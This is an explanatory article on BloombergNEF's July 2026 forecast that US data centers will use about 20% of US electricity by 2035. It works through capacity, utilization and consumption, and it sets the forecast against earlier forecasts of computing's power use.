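# BloombergNEF's forecast that data centers will use 20% of US electricity by 2035

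## What the forecast says and how its numbers are measured

A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses computers for storing and processing data, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. Data centers now use roughly 5% of US electricity, and the growth of artificial intelligence (AI) is pushing that share up. On 21 July 2026, the research firm BloombergNEF (BNEF) forecast that the share will reach about 20% in 2035.

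BloombergNEF's public summary, *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), puts US data center capacity at 118 gigawatts (GW) in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. The 2035 figure is 83% higher than BNEF forecast in December 2025. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one nuclear reactor, enough for around 750,000 US homes by the rule of thumb in Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?* (2025). Capacity was just over 47 GW at the end of 2025, according to Utility Dive's *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (2026), so BNEF expects it to reach about two and a half times that level by 2030 and more than four times by 2035.

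The percentages come from press reports of the same forecast. Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) puts data centers' share of US electricity at 5.9% in mid-2026, around 12% in 2030 and about 20% in 2035. Lloyd Arnold, a BNEF analyst who co-wrote the forecast, described the 2035 figure as "one unit of energy out of five" from every power plant in the country.

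TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) reported that BNEF names new AI facilities as the main driver. BNEF's summary attributes "more than half" of total capacity to AI training (teaching a model by feeding it data) and inference (running the trained model to answer users), while Tom's Hardware reported "nearly half". Under either estimate, a large part of the 194 GW serves other computing, including colocation, where an operator rents space to other companies. The 20% covers all data centers, so headlines that attribute it to AI alone overstate AI's share.

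### BNEF and its public record

BNEF is Bloomberg's energy research arm. The American Public Power Association says it covers commodity markets and the technologies behind the shift to a low-carbon economy. BNEF sells its forecasts, and only clients can read the full July report. Other readers must rely on the summary, some remarks by the analysts, and journalists' accounts of the full report.

BNEF tracks all the announced, planned and under-construction data centers it can find, then uses historic build rates to estimate how much of that pipeline developers will finish. Mark Daly, who co-wrote the forecast, told Latitude Media that those rates could be "too generous" given how hard it has become to build in the United States.

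BNEF uses "hyperscaler" for four companies with very large computing businesses: Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon Web Services. The forecast also refers repeatedly to two grid operators, PJM and ERCOT. PJM's grid covers Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 eastern states, including Virginia. It serves 67 million customers, according to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*. ERCOT's grid covers most of Texas.

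BNEF's summary doesn't include total US electricity use in 2035 or the share of their capacity that data centers will use, and a reader would need both to check the 20% figure.

### Why AI servers draw so much power

A conventional processor, or central processing unit (CPU), draws 100 to 200 watts. In an essay for BloombergNEF, Michael Liebreich attributed part of the rise in data center power use since 2020 to a shift from CPUs to graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations in parallel and drew up to 700 watts each. S&P Global gives a figure of up to 2,300 watts for Nvidia's later Rubin GPU, roughly double that of the previous generation, Blackwell. Nvidia began sampling Rubin to customers in February 2026.

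An AI server commonly holds four or eight GPUs. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that an eight-GPU server draws more than 4 kilowatts on average in 2026, including idle hours. In the study's central case for 2030, AI servers make up nearly 40% of all servers in US data centers but use 84% of the servers' electricity.

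Data centers also use electricity for cooling and power equipment. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy a whole facility uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Smith and colleagues put the national average at 1.45 in 2024, which means facilities used another 45 units of energy for every 100 that went to computing equipment. They estimate a PUE of only about 1.15 for facilities that serve AI equipment, so the high electricity use of AI data centers comes mostly from computing. Each new generation of chips does more calculations per unit of energy, but the amount of computing has grown faster than efficiency has.

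### Capacity, consumption and utilization

BNEF's 194 GW is installed capacity: the most power that completed data centers can draw at one moment. Electricity consumption is something else, the energy they use over a period, usually expressed in terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Utilization connects the two. It is the average power drawn divided by installed capacity. A year has 8,760 hours, so one gigawatt drawn without a break for a year comes to 8.76 TWh, and:

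*consumption (TWh) = capacity (GW) × utilization × 8.76*

At full power all year, 194 GW of data centers would consume about 1,700 TWh. At half power they would consume about 850 TWh.

Data centers as a group run below full power because operators keep spare equipment in case something fails, take machines down for maintenance, and size their inference systems for the busiest hours. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers use around 50% of the grid capacity they have requested, but warn that the figure is poorly documented. This is compatible with the common description of data centers as a constant load, since their power use can be steady at a level well below the maximum. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) assumes in its long-term outlook that servers draw about the same power at every hour of the day, according to OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on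 the rise* (2026).

Utilization strongly affects electricity consumption. In one scenario, Smith and colleagues kept the number of servers and the power capacity fixed but changed two assumptions about AI inference. They raised an idle AI server's power draw from 20% to 30% of its rated maximum, and the average computing load on inference servers in 2030 from 20% to 30%. (They call that computing load "utilization" too, but it means the share of the chips' computing capacity in use, not the share of a site's power capacity.) Together, these changes raised total data center electricity use by about a fifth.

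"Capacity" can mean the computing load that a building can support, or the grid connection its owner has requested, which also has to cover cooling and a safety margin. BNEF's summary does not specify which of these it means by "installed capacity". It may mean the first, because *Power for AI*, an earlier BNEF article by Kou and Limandibhratha, labels a chart of the project pipeline "IT load", meaning the computing equipment alone.

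Press reports often use "demand" for all of these measures. Utility Dive uses "demand" and "capacity" for the same 118 GW and 194 GW. Tom's Hardware calls 194 GW a "demand projection", and TechSpot says data centers will "require" 194 GW, which suggests a continuous draw. Energy Connects' *Supply Crunch Threatens US Need for 106 Gigawatts of New Power* (2026) describes BNEF's previous 2035 figure, 106 GW, as new demand, although that total included the roughly 40 GW that already existed. BNEF's own usage is also loose, with Kou and Limandibhratha using "power demand" for capacity and "hourly electricity demand" for consumption within two sentences. It is safest to read a figure in gigawatts as capacity unless the source specifies an average. A share of US electricity always refers to consumption.

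### From 194 gigawatts to one-fifth of US electricity

BNEF's April 2025 forecast can be used to estimate how close to full capacity 194 GW of data centers would have to run to use 20% of US electricity. In that forecast, Kou and Limandibhratha expected data centers to draw 49 GW on average in 2035 and account for 8.6% of US electricity demand. The calculation below is this reference's estimate, not BNEF's.

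1. An average draw of 49 GW over a full year is about 429 TWh.
2. If 429 TWh is 8.6% of the total, the total is about 4,990 TWh.
3. Subtracting the data centers leaves about 4,560 TWh for everything else: homes, shops, factories, electric vehicles.
4. Suppose that remainder still holds in the July 2026 forecast. If data centers take 20%, then 4,560 TWh is the other 80%, the new total is about 5,700 TWh, and the data centers use about 1,140 TWh.
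5. Spread over a year, 1,140 TWh is an average draw of 130 GW, which is 67% of 194 GW.

In the fourth step, taking 20% of the old total would give about 1,000 TWh, which is some 140 TWh too low, because additional data centers also increase the total. Between the two forecasts, data centers' share rises from 8.6% to 20%, a factor of 2.3, but their electricity use must rise by a factor of almost 2.7 to reach that share.

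The same effect softens the influence of utilization on the result. With 194 GW of capacity and the same 4,560 TWh for everything else:

| Utilization | Average draw | Data center consumption | Total US consumption | Data center share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 107 GW | 935 TWh | 5,500 TWh | 17% |
| 67% | 130 GW | 1,140 TWh | 5,700 TWh | 20% |
| 75% | 146 GW | 1,275 TWh | 5,840 TWh | 22% |

A fairly wide range of assumptions about utilization changes the projected share of US electricity by about five percentage points. Even if BNEF correctly predicts every data center that gets built, the share could be 17% rather than 20%.

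Utilization of 67% in 2035 is well above the 50% that Smith and colleagues use, though their figure is relative to requested grid connections, which include a margin. It is closer to what BNEF expected in 2025. Kou and Limandibhratha's figures imply utilization of about 46% in 2024 and 63% in 2035, and Latitude Media noted at the time that BNEF expected utilization to rise. The July 2026 forecast appears to include a similar rise. If consumption outside data centers grows at a steady rate between the levels implied for 2024 and 2035, a 12% share in 2030 requires about 56% utilization of the 118 GW. Holding utilization at 56% until 2035 would give a share of only about 17%, so on this estimate nearly three percentage points of the 20% come from higher utilization after 2030 rather than from more data centers.

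The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that BNEF hasn't changed its forecast for electricity use outside data centers since April 2025. If that use stayed at about its 2026 level, a 20% share would require only 59% utilization. Faster growth would raise the required utilization. Smith and colleagues take their national total from a forecast by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which monitors the reliability of the continent's power grids. That forecast implies about 4,850 TWh of consumption outside data centers as early as 2030, which would raise the required utilization to 71%. The range of 59% to 71% is wide, but every value in it is possible.

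If the 194 GW covers only computing equipment, the required utilization is lower, because cooling and other overhead account for part of the 130 GW average. At the PUE of 1.36 that Smith and colleagues expect for 2030, the computers would draw about 96 GW, or 49% of capacity.

BloombergNEF's later publication *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) forecasts that data centers worldwide will use 2,354 TWh in 2035, which allows a rough check on the US figures. The estimate of 1,140 TWh for the United States would be a little under half of that total, which is plausible for the world's largest data center market. If the 194 GW were a constant draw, the US share would be 72%.

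### How much data centers use today

The forecast's starting point of 5.9% is less certain than its precision suggests. EIA expects US electricity consumption of 4,269 TWh in 2026, according to *AI Could Consume 20% of U.S. Electricity by 2035, BloombergNEF Reports*, an article on CarbonCredits.com. BNEF's 5.9% of that total is about 250 TWh a year, or an average draw of 29 GW.

Other estimates of data centers' share of US electricity usually fall between 4% and 5%. Berkeley Lab put it at 4.4% in 2023, and Smith and colleagues, updating that work, estimate 192 TWh, or 4.7%, in 2024. Much of the gap with BNEF's figure exists because the estimates cover different dates. Smith and colleagues also project that data center consumption grew by 22% in 2025 and will grow by another 29% in 2026. Those rates imply about 234 TWh in 2025 and 302 TWh in 2026, or 5.6% and 7.1% of EIA's national totals.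 The laboratory's projection for 2026 as a whole is therefore higher than BNEF's figure.

The estimates differ even for the same year. For 2024, Kou and Limandibhratha's average draw of 16 GW equals about 140 TWh over the year, or 3.5% of US electricity, which is roughly a quarter less than Smith and colleagues' estimate. BNEF has since found that it undercounted in at least one respect, because capacity at the end of 2025 was 16% higher than it had forecast. Some of the rise from 3.5% to 5.9% may therefore reflect better counting rather than new consumption, but BNEF's public figures don't show how much.

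BNEF estimates electricity use by counting data centers, while Smith and colleagues count servers, multiply by the average power of each type, and add cooling and other overhead. They leave out cryptocurrency mining. Their server counts come from market research that they describe as uncertain even for past years, because the companies that design their own AI chips rarely disclose how many they install. When the reported GPU shipments for 2023 and 2024 were revised down, the laboratory lowered its estimates for past years too. EIA estimates that data center servers used 7% of the commercial sector's electricity in 2025, according to OK Energy Today. That figure is not comparable with BNEF's 5.9% because it excludes cooling and covers only one sector.

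A mandatory national survey would settle much of this, and EIA was still working toward one in 2026. In March, it began voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, D.C. (EIA, 2026). It had identified 196 companies operating data centers there and planned to ask each for the energy use of at least one site. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), which had pressed for a mandatory survey, pointed out that the pilots cover only a fraction of the country's data centers. EIA told the senator in April that it would finish the pilots by 30 September 2026 and then develop a mandatory survey.

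## Earlier forecasts, from flat demand to 106 gigawatts in December 2025

Forecasts of how much electricity computers will use go back to the 1990s, and they have been both too high and too low. On 31 May 1999, *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by Peter Huber, one of its columnists, and Mark Mills, an energy consultant. They estimated that the internet used 290 TWh of electricity a year, about 8% of US demand, and that all computers and chips used about 13%. They wrote that half of the grid would be powering the digital economy within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article and the letters and emails that followed it.

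Huber and Mills had multiplied a count of devices by an assumed power draw for each, and some of those figures were far too high. They assumed that a typical PC and its accessories drew 1,000 watts. Bruce Nordman and Alan Meier of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory replied in a letter to *Forbes* that a PC and monitor drew about 150 watts. Sleep modes and off switches brought the year-round average for an office PC, monitor and printer down to about 60 watts. Nordman and Meier, whose co-signers came from the Environmental Protection Agency and an electronics trade group, also accused Huber and Mills of counting twice as many PCs in businesses as there were.

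In *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’*, Koomey (2000) reported that he and his colleagues at the laboratory had rerun Mills's calculation with measured data and got a result about one-eighth as large. They estimated that running and manufacturing all office, telecommunications and network equipment took about 3% of US electricity. Growth in national retail electricity sales also slowed as the internet spread, from 2.6% a year between 1985 and 1995 to 2.1% a year afterward.

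Mills had written his original study for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of the coal supplier Western Fuels Association. Journalists kept citing his numbers after the rebuttals. Utility planners and regulators in the late 1990s also expected a large jump in demand soon, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. Instead, the power industry went through a downturn after the dot-com crash of 2001.

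### How efficiency kept demand flat

Data centers, a much narrower category than all digital equipment, did use more electricity each year in the early 2000s. Congress asked for a study, and Brown, Masanet and colleagues (2007), in *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency*, estimated that consumption had more than doubled between 2000 and 2006, to 61 TWh, or 1.5% of the US total. If efficiency kept improving only at its recent pace, they expected consumption to exceed 100 TWh by 2011 and peak load to rise from 7 GW to 12 GW, which would require ten more power plants. In their scenario where operators widely adopted the best practices of the day, consumption in 2011 fell below its 2006 level.

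The outcome was much closer to the second case. Berkeley Lab (2016) reported that data center electricity consumption leveled off around 2010. It had grown by 90% from 2000 to 2005 and 24% from 2005 to 2010, but grew by only about 4% from 2010 to 2014. The laboratory estimated that data centers used 70 TWh in 2014, which was still at least 30% below the earlier projection for 2011.

Slower growth in the number of servers explains some of this. The full 2016 report, by Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, shows annual growth in server shipments falling from 15% in the early 2000s to 5% and then 3%, with a dip in the 2009 recession. Greater efficiency explains most of the rest.

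Cooling improved first in many places because it had been wasteful. Operators used to chill whole rooms, but they began to separate the servers' hot exhaust from the cool air going in, and to use outside air when the weather allowed. Brown and colleagues had found that cooling and power equipment used half of all data center electricity in 2006. By 2014 that share was about 40%.

Servers also wasted less power while idle. Older machines drew nearly as much electricity idle as at full load, and newer hardware and software reduced that idle draw. Virtualization, which lets one physical server do the jobs of several, reduced the number of machines needed for a given amount of work. A company could replace five servers running at about 10% of capacity with one running closer to 50%. Cloud companies took this further by pooling the work of thousands of customers in very large data centers, where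 they had a strong commercial reason to keep electricity bills low.

To estimate the combined effect, the 2016 team held several measures of efficiency at their 2010 levels, including server utilization, idle power and cooling overhead. US data centers would then have needed over 600 TWh more between 2010 and 2020. The team still let chips improve, so this figure excludes the savings from faster processors.

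The pattern was similar worldwide. *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020) summarizes a study in *Science* that found global data center consumption rose just 6% from 2010 to 2018, from 194 to 205 TWh, while the amount of computing grew to 6.5 times its 2010 level.

### The rise that the 2016 forecast missed

In 2016, Shehabi, Smith and their co-authors expected demand to stay nearly flat, projecting 73 TWh for 2020, 4% more than in 2014. Their alternative scenarios were all lower, by as much as 45%. In *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) found that actual consumption from 2018 to 2020 had been higher than in any of those scenarios, which they acknowledged had not captured the rise of AI.

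The forecast underestimated growth in data centers' electricity use by much more than it underestimated the total. It projected a 4% rise over six years, from 70 TWh in 2014 to 73 TWh in 2020. By the new estimate, data centers already used 76 TWh in 2018. The laboratory also lowered its 2014 figure to 58 TWh (Berkeley Lab, 2025) after getting better data on servers and where companies kept them. By the revised figures, consumption grew by about 31% in four years.

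Servers with GPUs used less than 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023. Electricity use by conventional servers also grew, from about 30 TWh in 2014 to nearly 60 TWh in 2023. AI therefore accounts for a little over half of the increase in server electricity use over those nine years.

AI can't be the whole explanation, because conventional computing also grew quickly in the flat years. Demand rose partly because the earlier savings were hard to repeat. Cooling and power equipment fell to about 30% of data center electricity in 2023, so eliminating that overhead entirely would save only that much. Companies had also mostly finished moving out of small server rooms. Their internal data centers' share of server electricity fell from more than 60% in 2014 to about 10% in 2023, which left few old servers to consolidate.

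AI training leaves servers with less idle time to eliminate, so one server can't absorb the work of four others. Shehabi and colleagues assume that AI servers run for 75% to 85% of the year, at 60% to 80% of their rated power.

Das, Koomey and Schmidt (2025) report in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* that the energy efficiency of computing at peak output doubled about every 1.6 years until 2000 and every 2.6 years afterwards. They add that AI developers had been using the gains to build larger and better models, so electricity use still rose. In their view, efficiency raises total consumption only when the cheaper service is valuable enough to attract much new use, and developers short of chips or power have good reason to economize.

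When the *Science* study appeared in February 2020, its lead author, Eric Masanet, said in Northwestern Engineering's *Data Centers Use Less Energy Than You Think* (2020) that the remaining potential for efficiency would probably last "several more years" and that energy use could rise sharply later in the decade. Energy use did rise, but the increase in the United States had already started.

### The 2024 Berkeley report

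The laboratory's December 2024 report was the turning point in official estimates. Shehabi and colleagues estimated that US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, and projected that they would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7% to 12%. Data centers' electricity use had grown about 7% a year from 2014 to 2018 and 18% a year from 2018 to 2023, and the projection implied growth of 13% to 27% a year through 2028.

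Most of the width of that range comes from uncertainty about how many GPUs manufacturers would ship, how much power each AI server would draw, and how many hours it would run. Operators' choice of cooling systems also matters. The top of the range uses the high value for every uncertain input and the bottom uses the low value, so neither end was very likely. The laboratory's 2026 update placed actual consumption in 2024 near the low end.

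Data center use more than doubled from 2018 to 2023, but the increase was still hard to see in national statistics. The report's figures of 76 TWh, or 1.9% of US consumption, in 2018 and 176 TWh, or 4.4%, in 2023 imply a national total of about 4,000 TWh in both years. Lower consumption elsewhere had offset the 100 TWh that data centers added.

Das and colleagues, writing in February 2025 with funding from the chipmaker Nvidia, emphasized that total US electricity demand had been flat, and found no sign of "explosive" growth up to 2023. They also found that past forecasts by 14 utilities and grid operators, which produce about three-quarters of US electricity, had usually been too high. In 2023 the same companies had sharply raised their projections, to about 26% growth over ten years. This history is a good reason to be suspicious of utility forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about data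 centers, which grew even while total demand was flat.

In *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, Koomey warns of a "common tendency to overestimate" the energy effects of information technology. The 1999 episode and the 2007 projection fit that description, but the 2016 forecast, which Koomey co-authored, was too low. In both the 2007 and 2016 projections, the researchers extended a recent trend shortly before it ended.

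In the webinar *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report*, Shehabi (2025) presented the laboratory's three reports as a series of turning points. He said forecasts of three or four years can draw on chip orders and buildings under construction, and called longer ones "anyone's guess". BNEF's forecasts look ten years ahead.

### April 2025: 78 gigawatts

In a cautious April 2025 forecast for BNEF, Kou and Limandibhratha expected US data center capacity to grow from almost 35 GW in 2024 to 78 GW in 2035. They expected utilization to rise too, so average power draw would roughly triple to 49 GW, or 8.6% of US electricity demand.

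That draw comes to about 429 TWh over a year, so BNEF's forecast for 2035 was near the middle of the range that Shehabi and colleagues had given for 2028.

Kou and Limandibhratha called their forecast "relatively conservative". They attributed this to concerns about construction, not doubts about the market for AI. A developer has to secure land, a power supply and permits before putting up the buildings. BNEF estimated that the whole process takes about seven years in the United States, with 4.8 years of preparation and 2.4 years of construction.

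With a seven-year lead time, a typical data center that developers began planning in April 2025 would open in 2032. Nearly everything due to open before then should already have been on BNEF's list of projects, at least in an early form. Capacity for 2033 to 2035 would depend largely on projects that nobody had announced, about which a forecaster has the least information. Developers can also finish faster than average, for example by choosing sites that already have power.

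BNEF observed that companies building advanced AI models risked falling behind with any delay, and that they were choosing sites wherever they could find spare grid capacity, a quick connection, tax incentives and land. The four hyperscalers controlled 42% of US capacity. Amazon Web Services alone planned to grow from 3 GW to nearly 12 GW, an increase equal to about a fifth of the US growth BNEF forecast over the decade.

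BNEF thought more efficient AI might slow the growth in electricity demand. Its example was DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a "mixture of experts" design, which divides the work among smaller specialized networks and could make training cheaper. For the longer term, BNEF used a different method, estimating how much data people will use and how much energy it takes to process, store and move it. It forecast that data centers worldwide would use 1,200 TWh in 2035 and 3,700 TWh in 2050.

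### December 2025: 106 gigawatts

On 1 December 2025, about seven months after the April forecast, BNEF raised its forecast for 2035 by 36%, to 106 GW. The new starting point was 40 GW, according to De Chant (2025) in *Data center energy demand forecasted to soar nearly 300% through 2035*, so capacity would grow to a little over two and a half times its current level.

Energy Connects attributed the revision mainly to new projects in early planning. BloombergNEF's *AI and the Power Grid* reports that BNEF had added nearly 150 projects to its tracker in the past year. Almost a quarter of them were larger than 500 megawatts, more than double the share in the year before. Those sites alone would come to at least 17 GW if developers finished them all, compared with a total revision of 28 GW.

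Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* reported that only 10% of existing data centers had more than 50 megawatts of capacity, while most of those in development were above 100 megawatts. A few sites of a gigawatt or more were due to open within the next few years.

Early-stage projects are also the least certain. Developers often ask several utilities about power for the same data center before they pick a site, and Das and colleagues warn that anyone who adds up these proposals will count some projects more than once. Patricia Taylor of the American Public Power Association told Utility Dive that developers commonly "shop around" a project in neighboring areas. BNEF tracks projects across the whole country, so it should catch more duplicates than a single utility can, but it doesn't explain in its public summaries how it deals with them.

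BNEF expected AI training and use to grow from roughly 12% of data center capacity (about 5 GW) to close to 40% (about 42 GW) in 2035. Other computing would grow from about 35 GW to 64 GW, so AI accounted for a bit more than half of the expected growth. AI also raises utilization, according to Energy Connects, so its share of the additional electricity would be larger than its share of the additional capacity.

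The 12% is surprisingly low. Twelve percent of 40 GW, running at full power all year, would use 42 TWh. Shehabi and colleagues had estimated that AI servers with GPUs were already using over 40 TWh in 2023, before cooling, and companies installed many more over the next two years. Although the laboratory later lowered its estimates for 2023, the two figures are hard to reconcile if they describe the same machines. BNEF may have counted only facilities that mainly do AI work, leaving out AI servers in general-purpose data centers. If so, part of the later rise in AI's share could come from what BNEF counts as AI.

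Larger sites needed more land and power than the established markets could easily supply. BNEF had reported in April that urban sites made up 63% of existing facilities but only 39% of planned ones, although most data centers were still within 30 miles of a major city. By December it described northern Virginia, long the dominant market, as close to saturated. Developers there were moving to central and southern Virginia, and those in Georgia were looking beyond the Atlanta area. Utility Dive described a BNEF map with planned capacity extending south through the Carolinas, north through eastern Pennsylvania and out from Chicago along Lake Michigan, often in rural places on existing fiber-optic routes.

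In Texas, by contrast, developers were converting former cryptocurrency mines, which already have large power supplies, and choosing sites closer to cities and fiber lines. BNEF also warned that new power plants might not keep up with data centers in either PJM or ERCOT.

### Whether 106 gigawatts was high or low

Reporters disagreed about whether the new forecast was conservative. Utility Dive called it "one of the more aggressive load growth estimates to date," while Axios called it "still pretty conservative" compared with forecasts from Goldman Sachs, the consulting firms Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and McKinsey, and several others.

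The published comparisons mostly support Axios. In 2023, BCG estimated that data centers could reach 7.5% of US electricity by 2030, while BNEF's April forecast put them at 8.6% in 2035. Energy Connects' *AI and Affordability Dominate First Day of BloombergNEF Energy Summit* compares a BNEF estimate of around 400 TWh in 2030 with other forecasts of more than 1,000 TWh.

The lower forecast that Utility Dive cited as evidence of exaggeration still implied growth about twice as fast as BNEF's. The consultancy Grid Strategies thought utilities were overstating growth when they forecast 90 GW of additional data center load by 2030, and considered 65 GW more likely. BNEF forecast an additional 66 GW, but by 2035. BNEF's figure may have looked more dramatic to Utility Dive because the article compared it with a starting point of 25 GW in 2024, taken from the power equipment company Bloom Energy,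 rather than with BNEF's own 40 GW.

The whole group of forecasts faced more serious objections. London Economics International, in a study for the Southern Environmental Law Center, calculated that US data centers would need 90% of the world's chip supply to meet the projections for 2030, which it called "unrealistic". Investors worried that AI companies might never earn enough to pay for the construction. Both objections are weaker against a forecast that reaches a similar capacity five years later, though a collapse in AI spending would have undermined all the forecasts.

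BNEF's forecast was still 106 GW in April 2026. That month, BNEF analyst Katrina White told a conference in New York that political, bureaucratic and financial obstacles were slowing the supply of power, Energy Connects reported. Three months later, BNEF raised the forecast to 194 GW.

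## Why the forecast rose 83% between December 2025 and July 2026

BNEF raised its forecast for 2035 by 88 GW in less than eight months. That increase is larger than the 78 GW total it forecast for 2035 in April 2025. BNEF names newly announced projects as the biggest cause. A higher starting point and shorter development times also contributed.

### How BNEF makes its base case

BNEF calls its main forecast the base case. It hasn't published the full method, but its public statements and press reports show roughly how it works:

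1. BNEF keeps a database of individual data centers that records each one's capacity, owner and status, according to BloombergNEF's page about its data center research.
2. It sorts unfinished projects by stage. Utility Dive described a BNEF map from December 2025 with three stages: early-stage, committed and under construction.
3. It uses historic build rates to estimate how many of the projects developers will finish, Latitude Media reported.
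4. It uses typical development times to estimate when those projects will open. Development time includes preconstruction (land, power and permits) as well as construction.
5. It adds the expected new capacity to what already exists, year by year.

BNEF hasn't described the last step, but any forecast of this kind needs it.

Suppose a company starts work on a 1 GW campus in mid-2026, and developers have finished half of all similar projects in the past. (The one-half is invented, because BNEF hasn't disclosed its rates.) The campus would add 0.5 GW to the forecast. If the company is a hyperscaler, that 0.5 GW would appear in late 2031, because BNEF's typical development time for hyperscalers is 5.3 years. For any other developer, the typical time is 8.4 years, so it would appear at the end of 2034.

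Outsiders can't tell whether BNEF varies its build rates by project stage, project size or type of developer, or whether its forecast for the early 2030s relies only on projects that developers have already announced. In BloombergNEF's podcast episode *AI Data Centers* (2025), Ian Berryman, who leads the firm's energy systems modeling, said that project databases largely determine the next few years of its long-term energy outlook, and that a model gradually replaces them after that. BNEF may use a similar method for US data centers, but it hasn't said so publicly.

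A forecast based on announced projects tends to be low during a boom because it leaves out projects that developers have not yet announced. Consistent with this, *Data center boom may need 36% more power than previously thought* (Marshall, 2025) noted that BNEF's estimates of data center growth had tended to be lower than those of the federal government and other analysts.

### When the extra capacity would arrive

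BNEF raised its forecast for 2030 by 52%, to 118 GW, so the December figure must have been about 78 GW. About 40 GW of the 88 GW increase would therefore come by the end of 2030, and the other 48 GW between 2031 and 2035.

Some of the 40 GW already existed. The 16% error for 2025 that Utility Dive (2026) reported implies that BNEF had forecast about 41 GW for the end of that year, not 47 GW. If that was the December forecast, the full revision breaks down like this:

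| | December 2025 forecast | July 2026 forecast | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity at end of 2025 | 41 GW | 47 GW | 6 GW |
| Added in 2026–2030 | 37 GW | 71 GW | 34 GW |
| Added in 2031–2035 | 28 GW | 76 GW | 48 GW |
| Capacity in 2035 | 106 GW | 194 GW | 88 GW |

In December, BNEF expected developers to add a little over 7 GW a year until 2030 and less than 6 GW a year after that. In July, it expected about 14 GW a year until 2030 and 15 GW a year after that. The slowdown in the December forecast may have come mainly from its reliance on project announcements rather than from the market. Developers had announced fewer of the projects that would open in the 2030s than of those that would open sooner.

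The error for 2025 is small compared with the other two increases, but it means that capacity grew about twice as fast that year as forecast. Kou and Limandibhratha had put capacity at almost 35 GW in 2024, so a forecast of 41 GW for 2025 allowed for growth of about 6 GW. Actual growth was about 12 GW.

Part of that difference could be older data centers that BNEF had missed and later added to its database. But there also seems to have been a lot of new construction. SynMax, a company that tracks construction sites by satellite, independently estimates that the United States added about 11 GW of data centers in 2025. Almost every region ended the year with more capacity than BNEF had expected, and the largest difference was in Texas.

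BNEF published its last forecast of the year on 1 December, so it's odd that it was so far off. Developers can't have built an unexpected 6 GW in the remaining four weeks. Either BNEF's records were months behind, or the 16% refers to an earlier forecast. Utility Dive doesn't specify which.

If developers kept adding 11 or 12 GW a year, as they did in 2025, capacity would reach between 157 and 167 GW in 2035. That is 51 to 61 GW above the December forecast, so more than half of the 88 GW revision requires only the 2025 pace, and the rest requires building faster. This calculation does not consider whether the power supply can support even the 2025 pace for ten years.

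### The 101 gigawatts of new projects

The pipeline of announced US data centers grew by 101 GW between December 2025 and July 2026, according to BloombergNEF's summary. That is more than twice the capacity of all US data centers operating at the end of 2025. In the full report, BNEF refers to a "rapidly ballooning project pipeline" (quoted in Axios' *Future of Energy*, 2026).

BNEF analyst Nathalie Limandibhratha gave Utility Dive a slightly different account, saying that BNEF had added about 100 GW "in the last year". She was probably referring loosely to the same 101 GW, because if both statements were exactly right, the pipeline would hardly have grown in the second half of 2025, when BNEF was reporting a wave of new projects.

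She attributed the growth to the size of the projects as well as their number. A year earlier, BNEF had considered a 1 GW project large. By July 2026 it was tracking more than 70 projects of at least that size, and a few were as large as 10 GW. Together they would total at least 70 GW, so a fairly small number of decisions could change the forecast substantially.

Nobody has much experience with data centers this big. On a map published by MSCI, an investment data company, the largest site under construction is a 1 GW Amazon Web Services facility in North Carolina. The largest planned site is Fermi America's 11 GW campus in Amarillo, Texas.

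Money is one reason developers keep announcing projects. Latitude Media reported that the four hyperscalers could spend $700 billion in 2026. BNEF's Mark Daly said developers "want these projects built" and that this explains both the flow of capital and the growing pipeline.

Announcing a project commits a developer to very little, though, and most of the new projects are far from opening. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the July revision reflects projects entering the pipeline, not capacity under construction. BloombergNEF counted nearly 23 GW under construction worldwide in its podcast episode *What Really Determines Where Data Centers Get Built*. The research company GlobalData found that 526 of 583 data center projects announced in 2025 had not reached construction, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises*.

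Ohio Power's pipeline of proposed demand fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW after the utility introduced a tariff that required large customers to make financial commitments, BloombergNEF reported in November 2026. A utility's list of requests is probably less reliable than BNEF's list of projects, but both include plans that developers can drop at little cost.

BNEF says the new projects raised its forecast for 2030 as well as 2035. This is hard to reconcile with its own figures for how long projects take to develop. At the typical pace, a project started in January 2026 would open after 2030, in spring 2031 if a hyperscaler started it and in 2034 if another developer did.

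The likely explanation is that many of these projects were already under way when developers announced them. Kou and Limandibhratha measured development time from "the initial steps to full operation", and a developer can spend years securing land and power before making a project public. A large campus can also open its first buildings well before it is complete, and some projects will be faster than average. Still, the increase for 2030 depends on many developers having started work before their announcements, and BNEF's public figures don't show how many did.

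### Why 88 divided by 101 is not a completion rate

The 88 GW increase and the 101 GW of new projects don't cover the same set of projects, so their ratio of 87% isn't the share of announced capacity that BNEF expects developers to finish.

About 6 GW of the 88 GW increase is a correction to the starting point. Shorter development times may have moved the opening dates of some older projects from after 2035 to before it. Other older projects may have advanced from early-stage to committed since December, which would normally make them more likely to open. All three changes would add to the 88 GW but not to the 101 GW. But some of the 101 GW will open after 2035, and some will never open. The 101 GW could also be a net figure, since projects leave the pipeline when they open or when developers cancel them.

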